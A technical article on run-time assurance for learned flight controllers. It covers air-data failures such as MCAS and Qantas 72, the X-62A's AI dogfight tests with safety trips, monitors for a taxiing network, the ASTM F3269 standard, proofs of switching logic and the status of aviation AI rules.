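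A calculated angle can come from instruments that do not use the vanes. With the wings roughly level and little vertical wind, the angle of attack $\alpha$ is approximately the pitch angle $\theta$ minus the flight path angle $\gamma$. Early in flight 610, the recorder showed the nose 3° up and a climb of about 1,500 ft per minute. The radar ground speed was 322 knots, or about 32,600 ft per minute, so

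$$\gamma \approx \arctan\frac{1{,}500}{32{,}600} \approx 2.6°, \qquad \alpha \approx 3° - 2.6° = 0.4°.$$

This is too rough for a stall warning, but it would have been enough to show that a vane reading about 20° higher was wrong.

### Qantas 72: three sources and a false dive

An Airbus A330 pitched down in response to false data in 2008 even though it had three sources of angle-of-attack data. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft on 7 October when one of its three air data units began to output incorrect spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). As on flight 447, fixed flight control software acted on faulty air data, but on flight 72 its protections were active.

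The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The ATSB found that the other two units had worked correctly throughout.

The computers could reject a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then returned to live data, so a second spike at that moment could get through. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the finding that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The designers had not fully considered frequent spikes in their safety assessment in the early 1990s.

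This was the only known pitch-down of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although investigators never found what triggered the spikes, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. A test campaign would have been very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so engineers would have had to search for sequences of bad readings that could defeat the filter.

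### A takeover as a hazard

A supervisor with wrong measurements can take over from a healthy controller, and the backup may then act on the same false data. On the MAX, a single angle-of-attack vane both triggered MCAS and determined whether the danger had passed. The vane's reading never fell, so a release condition based on it could never be met.

Comparing the two vanes makes a false activation much less likely. Suppose, using an invented failure rate, that each vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and that a fleet flies a million hours a year. A function that relied on one vane would activate falsely about 10 times a year. If both vanes had to fail within the same hour, and the failures were independent, a false activation would happen about once every 10,000 years. The function would switch itself off about 20 times a year because the vanes disagreed. Independence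 is an optimistic assumption, because ice or a shared maintenance error can affect both vanes.

MCAS can acceptably switch off because pilots can fly the MAX without it. The "do no harm" rule in Auto GCAS follows the same reasoning. A supervisor around an unproven learned controller cannot simply switch off, so it needs enough independent sensors to keep working after one fails, and engineers have to analyse how it combines their readings both at a single instant and over time.

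Engineers also have to limit the supervisor's total authority. MCAS limited each command to 2.5° but did not limit the number of commands. Engineers can test for this problem by assuming a false takeover at the worst point in the flight envelope, letting it continue for as long as the software allows, and checking whether the pilot or primary controller can still recover.

The additional checks can produce false alarms. During flight tests of the revised MAX software, a warning light for stabiliser trim came on because the two computers were using slightly different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

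## Neural-network pilots in the X-62A test aircraft

Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let machine-learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, through air-combat manoeuvres. Engineers had tested these controllers in simulation but could not prove how they would behave in the air. A supervisory system dating from the 1990s therefore monitors the aircraft. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software and gives the safety pilot the ordinary F-16 controls. The safety pilot spends the whole test ready to take over, unlike the pilots of Air France 447, who received control unexpectedly.

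### An aircraft built for unproven software

The aircraft first flew in 1992 as an in-flight simulator, which imitates the handling of other aircraft. It had imitated the F-22 fighter and the X-38 re-entry vehicle, among others (Thurling and Landers, *VISTA*, 2001). In 1996 it flew an adaptive controller that identified how the aircraft's characteristics changed after the simulated loss of one side of its horizontal tail.

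The simulation software runs on separate computers and sends actuator commands to the F-16's flight control computer, which still contains the normal F-16 control laws. Those laws take over when the pilot or an automatic monitor disengages the simulation. Thurling and Landers therefore describe the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety. Programmers could change the software and have the aircraft ready to fly in under an hour.

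The experimental software also works within command limits. A sample settings page in the 2001 briefing appears to limit commands to between −2 g and +6 g. The simulation system as a whole could operate between −2.44 g and +6.8 g, at angles of attack up to 16°. This envelope is smaller than the F-16's, so the aircraft can overshoot a limit and still be recoverable.

If the aircraft approaches the edge of the smaller envelope, an automatic safety trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits, and engineers left them unchanged when upgrading the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, says that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The F-15's simulated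 hardovers showed a similar delay.

Gray says the school rated every AI test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The rating relies on the long record of the safety trips and the F-16 control laws behind them, so the school doesn't need to know much about the learned controllers to make it.

### A hazard analysis for formation flight

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed what could go wrong in a hypothetical experiment called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet with a similar simulation system.

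Their method is designed to find accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts first list the hazards. For Have Leash, these are flying too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvring violently enough to harm the pilot or aircraft, losing test data, and failing to carry out the planned test. They then map the signals that people and machines send each other. For each signal, they ask whether it would be dangerous to send it, omit it, send it at the wrong time, or sustain it too long or too briefly.

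In the resulting control structure, the network outputs pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands. A run-time assurance filter based on barrier functions makes the smallest changes needed to keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. A control selector then sends the aircraft either the filtered commands or the safety pilot's. An envelope monitor, which on the X-62A would be the safety trips, switches the selector to the pilot's commands when the aircraft crosses a limit.

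The table gives some of the unsafe control actions that Hobbs and colleagues identified.

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a collision or exceeds an envelope limit | Its training ignored safety | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the filter running |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | The angle of attack is outside the range the filter was designed for | The filter must work everywhere the envelope monitor permits |
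| The filter sends an unsafe command | The network has stopped sending commands | Use the network's last command, or assume that the current manoeuvre continues |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | It gives speed in feet per second, but the selector expects knots | Both must use the same units |
| The filter acts too late | Its computation takes too long | Finish with time to spare in each control cycle |
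| The filter sends nothing | Someone turned it back on when the aircraft was already outside a limit | Check the aircraft's position and warn the crew first |
| The envelope monitor does not switch to the pilot | The monitor has a fault | Default to the pilot and report the fault |

The units error could be severe. If the selector read a command for 500 ft/s as 500 knots, it would request about 844 ft/s.

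The analysis also requires the filter to avoid collisions using only manoeuvres within the envelope monitor's limits. Otherwise, if the wingman were about to hit the lead, the filter could command a turn that exceeds the monitor's g limit. The monitor would then disconnect both the network and the filter in the middle of the turn, leaving the safety pilot to avoid the collision. The filter must also respect the aircraft's structural limits and the pilot's physical limits, and intervene only when necessary.

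The aircraft must be in a recoverable state when the network takes control, so the interface must first check that the wingman is far enough from the lead aircraft and the geofence. The crew may change the geofence in flight only while the safety pilot is flying.

### Hard and soft constraints

Minimum separation and the geofence are hard constraints, which the filter enforces. Hobbs and colleagues add four soft constraints, which are desirable but which the filter does not enforce:

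- Within 500 ft of the lead, the wingman's nose stays at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail.
- Within 500 ft, the wingman stays level with or below the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- Between 300 and 100 ft, the wingman closes at less than 10 ft/s and avoids abrupt movements towards the lead.
- The wingman stays at least 50 ft from the path the lead has flown over the past minute, to avoid its jet wash.

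These distances are horizontal, except in the last constraint. To check the first one, the software calculates the gap between the wingman's nose and the lead's tail as

$$s = d\cos\theta - L - F.$$

Here $d$ is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reference points, and $\theta$ is the wingman's angle from directly behind the lead. $L$ is the distance from the lead's reference point to its tail, and $F$ is the distance from the wingman's reference point to its nose. Hobbs and colleagues set $F$ at 25 ft. If $L$ is also 25 ft, a wingman 200 ft away at 45° has a gap of 91 ft. At 70° and the same distance, the gap is 18 ft, which breaks the constraint.

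The danger of breaking a soft constraint often depends on how long the violation lasts. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but lingering in it can cause a loss of control. Training discourages the network from breaking these constraints, and the safety pilot watches for violations. The filter has no model of the jet wash and could steer into it to avoid a collision, so the pilot has to know that the filter does not protect against this hazard.

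Keeping the lead aircraft in view also depends on where the safety pilot sits. Hobbs and colleagues say the X-62A's safety pilot sits in the front seat, whereas Thurling and Landers say the pilot in command sits in the rear, where the view ahead is more obstructed.

The plan relies heavily on this pilot, since many of its requirements are to alert the pilot or follow a contingency plan that does not exist yet. In the diagram, the pilot's request for control also passes through the envelope monitor, so an undetected fault there could block both automatic and manual handover. On the real X-62A, safety pilots can disengage the AI independently, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

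Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early research. They leave it to later designers to decide how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily.

### From simulated opponents to a piloted F-16

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop software that pilots would trust in a dogfight (close-range air combat). A year later, AI controllers, which the programme calls agents, competed against each other, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

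The X-62A flights began in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four organisations that supplied agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The opponents and weapons were simulated. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including some for its own programme on longer-range combat.

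Developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron said the agents had learned from "billions" of simulations instead of records of human fights. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so developers added some before the live flights. Shield AI claims in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.

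Engineers could switch agents aboard the aircraft in minutes. They could also revise an agent using flight data and fly it again in as little as 14 hours, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*. Over 21 flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of what the Air Force calls flight-critical software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this pace to the safety trips, which let engineers fly updated agents without raising new airworthiness problems.

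In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, then to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, aircraft on a collision course would have covered 2,000 ft in about 1.1 seconds.

The X-62A made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to a Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, so it is unclear how many flights involved a human opponent.

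### What officials disclosed about safety

Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports that the safety pilots never had to use the disengagement switch during the dogfights. Hefron said that pilots never had to take control from the AI during the earlier flights. But automatic safety trips need no pilot action, and the official accounts don't give the number of trips.

Public accounts are also vague about compliance with training rules, which set limits such as a minimum distance between aircraft in practice combat. DARPA claimed in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The Air Force has not published flight data that would let outsiders check this. Shield AI's rules included a minimum altitude of 10,000 ft and a minimum separation of 1,000 ft. The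 company describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority, which is a weaker standard than zero violations and does not show how many occurred.

Shield AI discloses one problem with its agent. Pilots found that it closed in too aggressively when approaching for a gunshot, and engineers trained it to control its closing speed according to distance. As Hobbs and colleagues describe them, the safety trips monitor only the aircraft's own state, such as its speed and angle of attack, so they could not detect that the X-62A was approaching another aircraft too fast. Unless the X-62A had a separate collision monitor that officials have not described, safe separation depended on the agent's training and the pilots.

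Officials withheld the dogfight results on national security grounds. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not make clear whether he meant the live flights or simulations. Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 as its AI pursued a piloted aircraft at more than 550 mph (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

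### Certifying the filter instead of the network

A learned controller that flies safely in tests still needs certification for routine service. In April 2024, James Valpiani, the test pilot school's commandant, said that no path existed to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) had already proposed part of one in *Bridging the Gap*, arguing that engineers could satisfy some military airworthiness criteria by verifying a command filter instead of the network whose commands it filters.

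The criteria are in a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. Let $C$ stand for the properties they must verify in the controller, $V$ for those of the vehicle and $P$ for safe flight. The handbook's reasoning is then

$$C \wedge V \;\therefore\; P.$$

With a run-time assurance filter, whose verified properties are $R$, the argument becomes

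$$C' \wedge R \wedge V' \;\therefore\; P,$$

where $C'$ and $V'$ are sets of properties that should be easier to verify. The network's commands may be wrong, provided that every command passes through the filter and the filter outputs only safe ones. Engineers must show that the filter meets the conditions described earlier, such as finishing in time and using an accurate model of the vehicle. If there are several constraints, they must also show that one command can always satisfy them all.

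Rowanhill and colleagues list 51 pieces of evidence that an applicant would need. The largest group is proofs and other mathematical analysis, and much of the rest concerns simulations and expert reviews. They do not collect this evidence for a real aircraft.

They found two criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook for which directly verifying a neural network would be impractical. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards. The filter satisfies this only partly, because it covers only the hazards that its constraints prevent. In Have Leash, for example, it would cover collisions with the lead aircraft and departures from the geofence, but not a loss of control in the jet wash.

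Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the system's functions. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitations on using their argument for this criterion. That seems generous, because they treat satisfying the safety constraints as a main requirement of the control function, and a network could satisfy those constraints by keeping the aircraft safe without ever joining the formation.

The paper leaves out sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour, because the researchers ran out of time. The criteria in those sections could matter for an aircraft flown by a network. The argument therefore offers a way to meet one criterion and part of another, well short of airworthiness approval.

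Both this paper and the hazard analysis claim that conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours. Their source is a study of how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, so the figure is not an estimate for aircraft.

### Live sensors in 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested environments. In April 2026 the test pilot school addressed the lack of sensors with a campaign called HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to intercept a T-38 jet.

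Lockheed Martin claims 27 intercepts over eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The school's release on EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* attributes the count to both the school and the company. None of the three sources reports how many attempts failed or whether the safety trips intervened.

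A second campaign that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested another supplier's agent and "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The rules sound similar to the Have Leash filter, but the school did not publish how they worked or how often they intervened. Singletary and colleagues also used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test their barrier-function filter, but with a human pilot flying.

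The Air Force's VENOM programme is also modifying other F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. Piloted flights and autonomy tests had recently begun by July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

### Combat aircraft without a safety pilot

The Air Force plans to use lessons from these tests in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fight alongside piloted fighters. Shield AI is developing a run-time assurance system that it says will work on aircraft ranging from small drones to Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The system sits between the company's autonomy software, Hivemind, and the aircraft's flight controls, and intervenes if a command would cause a collision.

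*Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three sets of flight tests of Shield AI's collision-avoidance system. In June 2025 the system gave "pull up" warnings on a Cessna 170. In August it ran with Hivemind on a remote-controlled model aircraft and intervened to prevent a collision with simulated terrain. In November it combined ground avoidance with separation from other aircraft on a Bearhawk, a light aircraft. These tests support the basic idea, but none used a combat aircraft, and the results come from the company selling the system. Shield AI planned to offer it to customers by mid-2026.

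The Royal Australian Air Force describes a US–Japanese initiative, SAMURAI, to develop run-time assurance for uncrewed aircraft, but reports no test results. It is unclear from public accounts whether an uncrewed combat aircraft has flown with a run-time assurance system that can override a learned controller.

The X-62A's record is limited evidence for uncrewed aircraft because its supervisor can always hand over control to a safety pilot on board. In Have Leash, the safety pilot takes over after a fault, monitors the soft constraints and can check the sensors by looking out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft would need either an automatic backup controller and independent sensors to do these jobs, or a remote operator, who would lose control if the radio link failed.

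## A taxiing neural network and the civil standards for run-time assurance

The X-62A's supervisor could always give control to a test pilot. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, demonstrated run-time assurance on a taxiing aircraft, where the backup only has to brake. A neural network located the runway centreline, and fixed monitors could slow or stop the aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, which follows an industry standard for run-time assurance. That standard describes how to build such a system, but in late 2026 European regulators were still drafting their rules for machine learning in aviation.

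### Several measurements of the same distance

The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error. A conventional controller uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and must avoid unnecessary stops because a stationary aircraft blocks the runway for others.

Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network, and a fourth judges whether the network is working in familiar conditions.

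| Monitor | How it works | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When neither of the others is available |
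| Confidence | Checks whether the images resemble the training data | When the network might resume after a slowdown or stop |

A monitor selector continually picks the position monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. The choice matters because the monitors' errors grow at different rates, as an example with invented error sizes shows. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the position is wrong by 3 m after a minute. The inertial monitor is a last resort because it adds up its measurements twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds, but 18 m after a minute.

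### Slowing down before stopping

A second fixed component, the contingency manager, issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on where the aircraft would stop if it braked now.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It is 3 m off, pointing 10° away from the line, and can brake at 1.5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 33 m to stop and moves 5.8 m further sideways, coming to rest 8.8 m from the line. If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 1 m, the aircraft must start braking almost immediately. At 5 m/s it needs only 8.3 m to stop and comes to rest 4.4 m from the line. With the same allowance for error, the network could continue for about five more seconds before the aircraft had to brake.

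The slow command uses this margin to give the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to produce a more certain result, for example when the vision monitor detects the line again. Without this command, the contingency manager would have to stop the aircraft for many problems that clear up within seconds.

The Collins engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code matched them. They also used a tool to check that each component's guarantees were enough for the components that relied on it. This is strong evidence that the decision logic works as specified, but it doesn't establish that the position estimates are right.

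### Tests in the wrong light

The engineers trained the network badly to provoke errors. In one test, a network trained only on morning images had to work at 4 pm, and in another, one trained only on afternoon images had to work at noon. The monitors intervened when the predicted cross-track error grew too large, and Cofer concludes that they kept the aircraft safe.

Cofer does not report how many runs the engineers made, how many runway departures the monitors prevented, or how often the monitors stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. The tests therefore show that the mechanism can work against one kind of fault, a mismatch in lighting, but not whether it avoids unnecessary stops. A very cautious monitor would keep the aircraft safe but cause such stops. Cofer also does not describe any test in which a monitor was wrong.

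NASA researchers He and Schumann studied a similar taxiing network in a flight simulator. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* compares two networks. One was more accurate overall but failed when certain parts of the camera lens were dirty, and the other was less sensitive to dirt. A monitor switches to whichever network suits the conditions, or to a verified fallback if neither does.

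One example rule switches to the second network after 11 am if the image has been fuzzy for 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. The delays prevent rapid switching, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 50 m during the 10-second wait. He and Schumann regard the monitor's check that the new network is safe as assured. That seems too strong, because the boundaries between good and bad conditions come from a statistical model of simulator runs. Those boundaries could be wrong even if the code that applies them has been verified.

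### Whether the monitor can be simpler than the network

Cofer's concern about the whole approach is that engineers may be unable to define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, they can at least partly do so. The GPS and inertial monitors do ordinary arithmetic on signals whose errors engineers know how to bound, and they don't interpret images. They can also be less accurate than the network, because following a painted line takes more precision than detecting that the aircraft is about to leave the runway.

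The vision monitor is a weaker case. Its code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but glare, snow or a worn line could mislead both. Inspecting the code can show that it finds edges correctly, but not that the edge it finds is the centreline. Engineers cannot fully describe what a centreline looks like in every kind of weather, which is much of the reason for training a network.

The confidence monitor may be the hardest to verify, because there is no simple definition of an image that resembles the training data. Collins limits the possible harm by using this monitor only to help decide when the network may resume. If the confidence monitor is wrong, the position monitors can stop the aircraft again. Cofer also lists monitors that check the network's internal activity for patterns associated with mistakes. Engineers would first have to identify those patterns, and their tests may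 not include the mistakes that matter.

A simple monitor is therefore possible when another sensor measures the same quantity in a different way. If the network had to spot a vehicle on the runway, neither GPS nor accelerometers could reveal that it had missed one. Collins's next problem, collision avoidance in flight, is easier to monitor because aircraft broadcast their positions by radio and a monitor can calculate the separation directly. The intended guarantee still depends on assumptions about how the other aircraft behave.

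### The standard's design pattern

The 2017 edition of ASTM standard F3269 guided the Collins design. In 2021, ASTM replaced it with *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM wrote the 2021 edition mainly for unmanned aircraft but says parts may apply to aircraft with crews.

The standard uses the term "complex function" for any function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. This could be a neural network, a commercial component with no source code, or a human pilot. Developers must assure the four components around it. These are a safety monitor, a switch, a recovery function (the standard's name for the backup controller), and an input manager, which rejects invalid data and checks the rest for consistency.

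The consistency check compares independent measurements using a known model of how they should relate. Comparing the nose angle with the flight path in this way could have exposed the faulty vane on the first 737 MAX that crashed.

The designer defines two limits. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, starts a recovery, and crossing the outer limit means the run-time assurance has failed. The gap between them must leave enough room to detect the problem, choose and start a recovery function, switch to it, and complete the manoeuvre. In the taxiing example, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s moves sideways at 0.87 m/s. If detection and switching take a second, the threshold must be at least 2.3 m inside the outer limit, which allows 0.87 m for the delay and 1.4 m for braking.

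The standard also defines coverage, the set of conditions in which the protection works. If monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour throughout the set $D_{M_j}$, and recovery function $i$ can keep the vehicle safe throughout $D_{RF_i}$, the coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

At least one monitor and one recovery function must work at every point where the network steers. Suppose that a GPS monitor works on the first 2,000 m of a 3,000 m runway, a vision monitor works from 1,500 to 2,600 m, and the brakes are adequate up to 2,800 m. The network may then steer only on the first 2,600 m, which is the coverage. If the vision monitor worked only from 2,300 m, the coverage would have a 300 m gap, which the aircraft would have to cross under some other control.

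### What the standard leaves to the applicant

The standard sets almost no numbers. Most of its requirements oblige the applicant to make a decision and justify it.

| The designer must | The applicant decides |
|---|---|
| Build the fixed components to the necessary level of assurance | The level, through a safety assessment |
| Define the outer limits and the trigger threshold | Their values |
| Quantify all delays, from the sensor to the end of the recovery | How much delay is acceptable |
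| Work out the coverage and operate only within it | How to prove that each point belongs to it |
| Prevent harmful jolts when the source of commands changes | What counts as harmful |
| Resolve conflicts between monitors | The order of priority |
| Detect and handle failures of the fixed components | The method |

Some important protections are recommended but not required. They include choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms, preventing rapid switching, adding safety margins and not using run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed complex function. A system could therefore formally comply yet intervene so often that operators want to turn it off, the outcome that the designers of Auto GCAS worked hardest to avoid.

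In *ASTM F3269*, written while the standard's 2021 edition was still a draft, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind that edition. They say that the fixed components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the network could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all have to meet the most demanding level. Assurance becomes easier only because these components are simpler. With the fixed components assured to that level, developers could replace the network after certification with little or no new approval, one of the standard's stated aims.

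One of their examples, contributed by a software specialist at the FAA, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Run-time assurance keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, and the pilot, as a second backup, can disengage the autopilot or take over the controls. The example illustrates an architecture and does not mean that the FAA would approve such an autopilot.

### A machine-checked proof of the switching rule

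NASA researchers have proved the safety of this switching pattern using PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues model the vehicle's continuous motion and the software's discrete decisions together, with the learned controller as a black box.

Let $S$ be the safety requirement and $M$ the condition under which the learned controller may stay in control. $G$ is a condition that guarantees a safe handover, much like being in the recoverable set. For a particular vehicle, engineers must prove three things:

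1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. Starting from a safe state, every monitored run of the learned controller keeps $S$ true and ends with $M$ or $G$ true.
3. Starting from $G$, the backup keeps $S$ true however long it runs.

The general theorem then guarantees that $S$ always holds. If the backup can return control, engineers must also prove that $M$ holds whenever the return condition is met.

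One example has two drones flying towards each other along a street. The drone with the learned controller can move sideways to let the other pass. They must stay at least $D$ apart, and neither flies faster than $V_{max}$. The learned controller may keep control while they are approaching if the gap is larger than

$$D + 2V_{max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the longest time between checks and $A$ is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by $D$. With invented values of 20 m for $D$, 10 m/s for $V_{max}$ and 2.5 m/s² for $A$, the sideways movement takes 4 s. If the supervisor checks every second, it must intervene at 120 m. If it checks every 2 s, it must intervene at 140 m.

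In another example, one drone follows another and must brake before it gets too close. If the follower can be up to 10 m/s faster, brakes at 2 m/s² and checks the gap every second, the published formula gives a minimum gap of $D$ plus 24 m. But the follower could close 10 m before the next check and another 25 m while braking, so it needs $D$ plus 35 m. The formula subtracts the effect of braking over 6 s, although the drone brakes for only 5 s. This is probably a misprint, because PVS should have rejected a proof based on it. An engineer who copied the published formula would still get an unsafe monitor, so the flight software has to use the version PVS checked.

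The proof makes the usual assumptions that checks are timely, the backup is trustworthy and the model of the vehicle is accurate. In both examples it also assumes known limits on speed, and the formulas don't allow for sensor errors. Slagel and colleagues say they don't address the many difficulties of putting run-time assurance into an industrial system. Their work makes the switching logic very secure, and most of the remaining risk lies in the proof's assumptions.

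### Storing every wrong answer

For some learned functions, engineers can find all the mistakes before flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) applies this idea to collision avoidance. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice from a precomputed table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB.

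A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net is a small second table that contains the correct answers for only those entries. In flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. Unlike a run-time monitor, the safety net does not have to detect from the situation that the network is failing.

The researchers built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. They wanted the networks to memorise the tables, so they used the same data for training and testing. They tested every table entry instead of a sample.

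| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations tested, in total | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the flight computer's memory. They produced results in less than a tenth of a millisecond, well within the one second available, but the researchers measured this on a powerful workstation. With a worse network, the safety net would have to be larger, but the combined system would be just as accurate.

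The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. Real positions and speeds fall between the entries, and the software rounds them to the nearest one. The horizontal system divides the full circle of bearings into 41 values. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can shift the apparent position of an aircraft 10,000 ft away by nearly 800 ft. The original system reduces this problem by interpolating between entries. An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover whole regions between entries, but only for a narrower set of encounters.

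The simplified systems also leave out much of the real problem. In the horizontal one, both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable table for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version. They expect a production system to be considerably larger and don't claim that it would fit.

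The method also needs a correct table to compare the network with and a list of inputs short enough to check. The taxiing network has neither. Even an image of 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{256}$ possible versions, or about $10^{77}$.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) summarised its work on machine learning for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The agency had published guidance, but its proposed specifications were not final. The table combines this summary with the status of the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards.

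| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026 as a proposal |
| EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025 as a proposal |
| SAE/EUROCAE statement of concerns | Published |
| SAE/EUROCAE taxonomy | Published |
| SAE/EUROCAE process standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft at the latest confirmed stage |

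EASA's guidance distinguishes three levels of automation: at Level 1, AI assists people; at Level 2, it can make decisions and act under human oversight; and at Level 3, it can operate with little or no real-time human intervention. Issue 2 of the EASA concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not apply to a network that controlled an aircraft without human supervision.

EASA says the proposed specifications respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September summary doesn't list that proposal.

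The joint committee began work in 2019, and neither of its two published reports provides a way to certify anything. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlines what a standard would need. SAE International's 2024 report of the same title provides a taxonomy and explicitly offers no guidance.

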